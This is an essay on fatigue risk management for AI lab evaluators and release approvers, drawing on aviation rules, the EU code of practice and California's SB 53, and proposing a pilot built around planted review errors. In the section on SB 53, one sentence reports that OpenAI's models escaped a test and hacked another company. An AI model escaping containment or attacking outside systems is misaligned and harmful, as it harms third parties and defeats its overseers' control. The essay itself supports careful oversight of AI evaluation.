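Only six people may understand a particular test, and a lab could fairly say that it can't send any of them home. This is a good reason not to impose a weekly cap without hiring. It is a much weaker reason to reject the narrow rule, which delays an expert's approval but doesn't replace the expert. The second approver is harder to find, since everyone senior in a small lab may be part of the sprint. The lab would have to choose someone weeks earlier and keep that person's evenings free. IndiGo, the Indian airline, had nearly two years to prepare for stricter limits and still ran short of pilots, so a lab can't leave the planning to launch week.

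Handovers cause less trouble for release approvers than for hospital staff, because the same person reads the evidence on Thursday and decides on Friday. Evaluators do need handovers, since a single test can run for 34 hours. The nuclear rule sensibly lets plants exclude time spent briefing the next shift from staff working hours, so nobody has to cut a briefing short to stay within a limit.

Salaried staff rarely record their hours, and many would resent having to. For approvers, the lab needs to know only when the last result arrived, when each approver agreed and when each woke up. The company's systems probably already record the first two. The second approver would also have to confirm a week of nights off. The objection is weaker still in the EU, where the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that employers must have a reliable way of measuring each worker's daily hours.

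Labs also worry that any delay helps their rivals. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. The group estimates that if a lab observed the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In proportion, a 12-hour wait would delay them by between half a day and a day. Even that is probably too high, because the narrow rule wouldn't stop researchers from working while the approvers slept. A lab might still lose a day's headlines to a competitor, but that commercial cost is small compared with the risk of releasing a dangerous model.

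The hardest objection to answer is that people will work without recording it. Someone the lab sends home at 8 p.m. can keep reading test results until 1 a.m. The nuclear rule has a small gap of this kind, because it doesn't count unscheduled work from home, such as a phone call, that takes no more than about 30 minutes during a break. A 25-minute call at 3 a.m. would interrupt the worker's sleep, but the rule would still treat the ten-hour break as uninterrupted.

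The narrow rule is harder to evade because approval is a definite act at a specific time. But an approver can decide at 1 a.m., go to bed and sign at 10 a.m. without looking at the evidence again. The lab could ask approvers to write their reasons in the morning, after rereading the main results. Some would still paste in what they had written the night before, which the rule can't prevent.

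## A fatigue risk management system for an AI lab

A rule about final approvals would do little for evaluators who sleep badly for two weeks before the approver reads their report. Airlines manage this kind of problem with a fatigue risk management system (FRMS). An AI lab could copy most of its parts fairly cheaply, but showing that the system prevented bad decisions would be much harder. Managers could also ignore its findings, because no law limits the hours of most lab staff in the United States.

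### The parts of the system at a lab

A lab's policy would have to list the decisions it covers. A reasonable list is a model's public release, its first general use inside the company, the restart of a training run that staff paused for safety, and the sign-off on each safety evaluation. The policy should also name a deputy for every approver and every test. The FAA similarly expects airlines to keep reserves who can replace a tired crew member. An evaluator without a deputy knows that if they withdraw because of fatigue, the test may not happen.

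Hours worked are the easiest data to collect. Before a launch, the lab would record how many hours it expects testing to take, and afterwards it would compare that estimate with the hours people worked. Suppose a plan assumes 50 hours a week for each evaluator and they work 72. A single overrun like this could be bad luck, but if it happens before four launches in a row, the planning is wrong. The FAA proposed a similar test of airline schedules in 2010 and then dropped it. Few salaried staff log their hours, but computer log-ins would give rough totals for a team.

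The FAA says there is no easily obtainable biological marker of fatigue, so airlines have to rely on sleep records and performance tests. The agency suggests occasional studies where constant monitoring is impractical. During two sprints a year, a lab could ask volunteers to keep a sleep diary, wear a wrist monitor and take a five-minute reaction test before they review results. The reaction test would probably be the least useful, since it measures attention and not whether someone can change their mind about a model.

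Fatigue reports could be more useful at a lab than at an airline, because a lab can redo most of its work. If an evaluator reports that she read records 300 to 420 after midnight and doesn't trust her notes, a colleague can reread those records. The report would need to include only how long she had slept, how long she had been awake and what someone should recheck.

The lab should also review decisions it later reversed, such as a release it withdrew or a test result it corrected. The FAA wants airlines to trace the root cause of an incident, including how tired people were and why. Few people can remember how they slept months earlier, so the lab would have to ask when they approve a decision. Two questions would be enough: how long did you sleep last night, and when did you wake up?

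The lab would need the same answers about sleep for decisions that turned out well. If eight of 20 reversed decisions (40 per cent) followed a night of less than six hours' sleep, and 40 per cent of the sound decisions did too, short nights made no visible difference.

Finally, a lab would need a committee to act on the data. The FAA wants marketing staff on an airline's fatigue committee because they help set the schedules that tire crews. A lab's committee would likewise need whoever picked the launch date, along with evaluators and a chair who isn't responsible for the product. It should be able to postpone a launch by up to a week on its own authority, though the chief executive could overrule it in writing.

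The FAA warns against committees that act only after someone reports a problem and treats frequent preventive changes as a sign of a highly effective system. If a lab's committee moved no deadlines during a year of 90-hour sprints, it probably had no real power.

### Why release decisions are too rare to measure

In an invented example, a lab makes 30 of these decisions a year, half of them by tired approvers. Rested approvers get 10 per cent wrong and tired ones 20 per cent. Doubling the error rate is a large effect, but after a year the lab would expect only 1.5 wrong decisions from the rested approvers and three from the tired ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

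A common standard is to study enough cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The number of decisions this takes in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = 196$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Two groups of 196 decisions total almost 400, or about 13 years' worth. If tired approvers made only a quarter of the decisions, the comparison would take about 20 years.

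Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the lab eventually learns which decisions were wrong, and some faults never come to light. After 13 years the models, the tests and most of the staff would also be different, so the answer would describe the lab as it used to be.

### Planting errors in evaluation reviews

Evaluators review reports far more often than approvers release models, so the lab could get an answer sooner by planting known errors in those reports and counting how many the evaluators catch. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag.

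A planted error might be a summary that records the model as having failed a task when the log shows that a tool crashed at the second step, a table of results that leaves out six runs, or a safeguard test run on the wrong version of the model. If reviewers miss these errors at the same invented rates, 10 per cent when rested and 20 per cent when tired, the lab still needs about 400 attempts, which 20 reviewers could complete by doing 20 each.

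A planted error could end up in a real decision, so someone outside the approval chain should keep a list of the errors and remove each one as soon as the review is finished, before anyone relies on the report. The lab should tell staff in advance that it plants errors, and managers should never see individual scores. The errors should also be fairly rare, because a reviewer who finds one every hour will start to look harder than usual.

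This method tests whether tired people miss more errors. It can't show how often those errors would have led to a bad release, because a committee might have caught them. It also works only for errors with a known answer. When Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5, staff had seen the scores and judged them acceptable, so the company would have learned little about that decision from a test of spotting errors.

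A harder version of the test could come closer to measuring judgement. A reviewer would write a conclusion and then receive a corrected result that undermines it, and the lab would check whether the reviewer changes the conclusion. In experiments, sleep-deprived volunteers did badly at this sort of adjustment, though most had been awake for much longer than an evaluator usually is.

The lab should give the same planted errors to the AI models that already read most of its records. If the models catch nearly all the errors that tired people miss, a better automated check may cost less than giving staff more time to sleep, at least for errors of that kind.

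### No regulator to judge equivalent safety

The regulator approves an airline's FRMS and later audits whether it meets its goals in practice and whether the airline responds to what it finds. Nobody approves or audits how an AI lab manages fatigue.

An outside auditor could take over the later checks, and the FAA already recommends an occasional independent audit for airlines. The initial approval is harder to replace. Instead of a legal limit, a lab could use its own ordinary weeks as the standard and check whether people in a sprint sleep about as much and catch about as many planted errors as they usually do. But if the lab's ordinary weeks are already exhausting, a sprint could pass this test and still be unsafe.

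### Staff who fear for their pay or standing

One night off costs a salaried evaluator no pay, but the fear of a bad performance review could still stop people reporting fatigue.

The best response is to rely less on people reporting their own fatigue. If the records show that someone has worked past midnight three nights running, a deputy could automatically take over their next review, and nobody would have to admit to being tired. Reports that people do file should go to someone outside their line of management, with managers seeing only totals. In a team of six, managers could often guess who had filed a report, so the lab would have to combine the totals for several teams.

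Conversely, managers may worry that staff will claim to be tired to get a day off. Franklin admits that this could happen, but says that far fewer crew members do it than keep working when they shouldn't. He bases this on surveys, studies and fatigue consultants' experience, but gives no figures. Colgan's managers came to believe that false claims were more common. A lab can be more relaxed about false reports than either Franklin or Colgan's managers, because a false report at a lab usually delays a review by a night and doesn't strand passengers.

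### Privacy in sleep monitoring

A wrist monitor worn at home records sleep lost for reasons that are none of an employer's business, such as a sick child, a late party or insomnia after a divorce. It also creates a record that a court might later demand, and a lab's lawyers may not want evidence that an approver slept for four hours before agreeing to a dangerous release.

Outside researchers could hold the individual data, give the lab only group averages and delete the rest. Participation would have to be voluntary, so the most exhausted people might opt out, and the averages would then make staff look better rested than they are. This would make the data less useful, but the lab could manage without monitors altogether, since working hours, fatigue reports and planted errors don't depend on them. The questions at approval are less intrusive because they cover only the night before a decision.

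The lawyers' objection is harder to answer, because a company that prefers not to know how tired its approvers are will not run any version of this system well.

### A system with no limit beneath it

An airline has a reason to collect good fatigue data, because it needs them to get permission to fly beyond the usual limits. A lab with no limits on working hours needs no such permission and can ignore data that show a problem without losing any freedom, so an FRMS by itself would influence a lab much less than an airline.

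A legal duty to manage fatigue can exist without a special cap on hours. Franklin notes that aircraft maintenance firms in Europe must consider fatigue when they plan staffing, even though their staff have no such cap. But an aviation authority oversees those firms, while a lab's own committee answers to the executives who set the launch date.

A lab could set the missing limit itself by adopting the narrow rule on final approvals and allowing exceptions only through the FRMS. If a team wanted to let people approve releases after up to 18 hours awake instead of 16, it would first have to show that approvers caught about as many planted errors at 18 hours as at 16, which would give the people in the biggest hurry a reason to want good data.

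### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* (online copy from the Future of Life Institute), companies commit to giving the people who manage systemic risks enough resources, including staff. They also commit to a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company does not retaliate, even through a negative evaluation, against anyone who gives the authorities information about those risks.

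None of the measures on responsibilities, resources and culture mentions fatigue or working hours. The protection from retaliation would rarely help a tired evaluator either, because telling a manager "I'm not fit to do this tonight" is not a report to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does connect these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. A company would have a good argument for treating fatigue management as part of its risk culture, but it could equally leave fatigue out.

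The code gives more useful guidance on time. An appendix says that evaluation teams should have adequate staffing and enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Over 20 business days, the six people with 600 hours of testing to do would each work five hours a day on it, instead of 100 hours in one week.

That would reduce exhaustion more than any fatigue form. But the 20 days are an example, not a minimum, and a team that has to run four evaluations in one month could still be working at midnight.

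### Turning a lab's promise into a duty in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, contains no rule on working hours, staffing or fatigue. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. An evaluator who reported only being too tired to do a good review would rarely meet that test. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's response. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the protections as a "mixed picture" compared with an ideal law.

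However, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab chose to include its rule on approvers' rest in that framework, breaking the rule would probably also break state law. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and an evaluator who reported the breach would have legal protection.

This also gives a lab a reason to word its promise vaguely or leave it out. The lab could remove the rule later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is also small. The law counts a developer as large only if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

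The law may change. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked another company, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Who could check it

The EU's AI Office is the strongest candidate. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) says the office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

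Companies that sign the code agree to track the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show the office evidence on request. The office could therefore start, without a new law, by asking how many people and business days each evaluation team had. The answers would show where to look for fatigue.

In September 2026, California adopted laws that create a state register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An auditor could compare a lab's planned hours with its actual hours and check whether the committee had ever moved a date. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A state could go further by requiring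 developers to say in their frameworks how they manage fatigue, without setting hours itself.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

A lab's FRMS would normally cover only its own staff, but outside evaluators work to the same launch date and have less power to change it. Some legal protections also exclude them. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed.

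The EU code's appendix on time and staffing also applies to outside evaluations. But a company may accept the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough people, and evaluators who hope to be hired again have a reason to give it. A better safeguard would be a contract that starts the testing period only once the evaluators have working access to the model. If access arrives three days late, or the lab replaces the model halfway through, the evaluators get the lost time back.

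Government bodies have a similar problem, which can leave a regulator poorly placed to tell a lab that its evaluators look overstretched. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have reportedly suffered from repeated rounds of intense testing before launches. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote that the AI Office's few staff "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

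A government institute usually can't postpone a company's launch, but it could publish how many working days it had with each model so readers can judge how much weight to give the results.

### A pilot that a lab could run in a year

In the guide by IATA, ICAO and IFALPA, airlines complete a trial phase before they launch an FRMS. A lab with 20 reviewers could run a useful trial over four three-week sprints.

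Each week, every reviewer would receive two reports, each containing a planted error. A computer would randomly assign each report to be reviewed either the evening it arrived or the next morning, after at least ten hours off work. Over 12 weeks, this would give 480 reviews, 240 at each time. Random assignment matters because the weeks when people are most tired often also have the most confusing results. A rested colleague would recheck the real content of every evening review so that the experiment didn't put a release at risk.

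The main measure would be the share of planted errors that reviewers missed. The lab would also record planned and actual hours, fatigue reports, how many required tests each team finished, and every date the committee moved. Volunteers would keep sleep diaries.

If reviewers missed 20 per cent of the errors in the evening and 10 per cent in the morning, the trial would have about an 87 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they instead missed 36 of 240 (15 per cent) each time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about six percentage points in favour of the morning to six in favour of the evening. The lab could then rule out an improvement of seven points or more, which would count against making reviewers wait overnight. These figures are calculated as if every review were independent, so the true uncertainty would be somewhat larger if a night's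 rest helped some reviewers much more than others.

The sleep diaries would help to interpret a result like that. If reviewers slept no better before the morning reviews than before the evening ones, the trial would have tested a delay rather than rest. The iCOMPARE trial of interns' hours had a similar problem, because it barely changed how much the interns slept. One good night may also be too little to recover from two weeks of short ones. If the morning reviews were better, that could be partly because people notice more when they return to a report after time away from it. An overnight wait would still be worth having, but the result would be weaker evidence about fatigue.

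Two other results should count against the system. The first is that reviewers catch more planted errors but leave more of the required tests unfinished, in which case the lab would need extra days or staff as well as rest. The second is that evaluators work far beyond their planned hours in all four sprints and the committee moves no dates. The management system would then have failed, no matter how much a night's sleep had helped the reviewers.

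The lab should write these criteria down before the first sprint and give a copy to someone outside the company.
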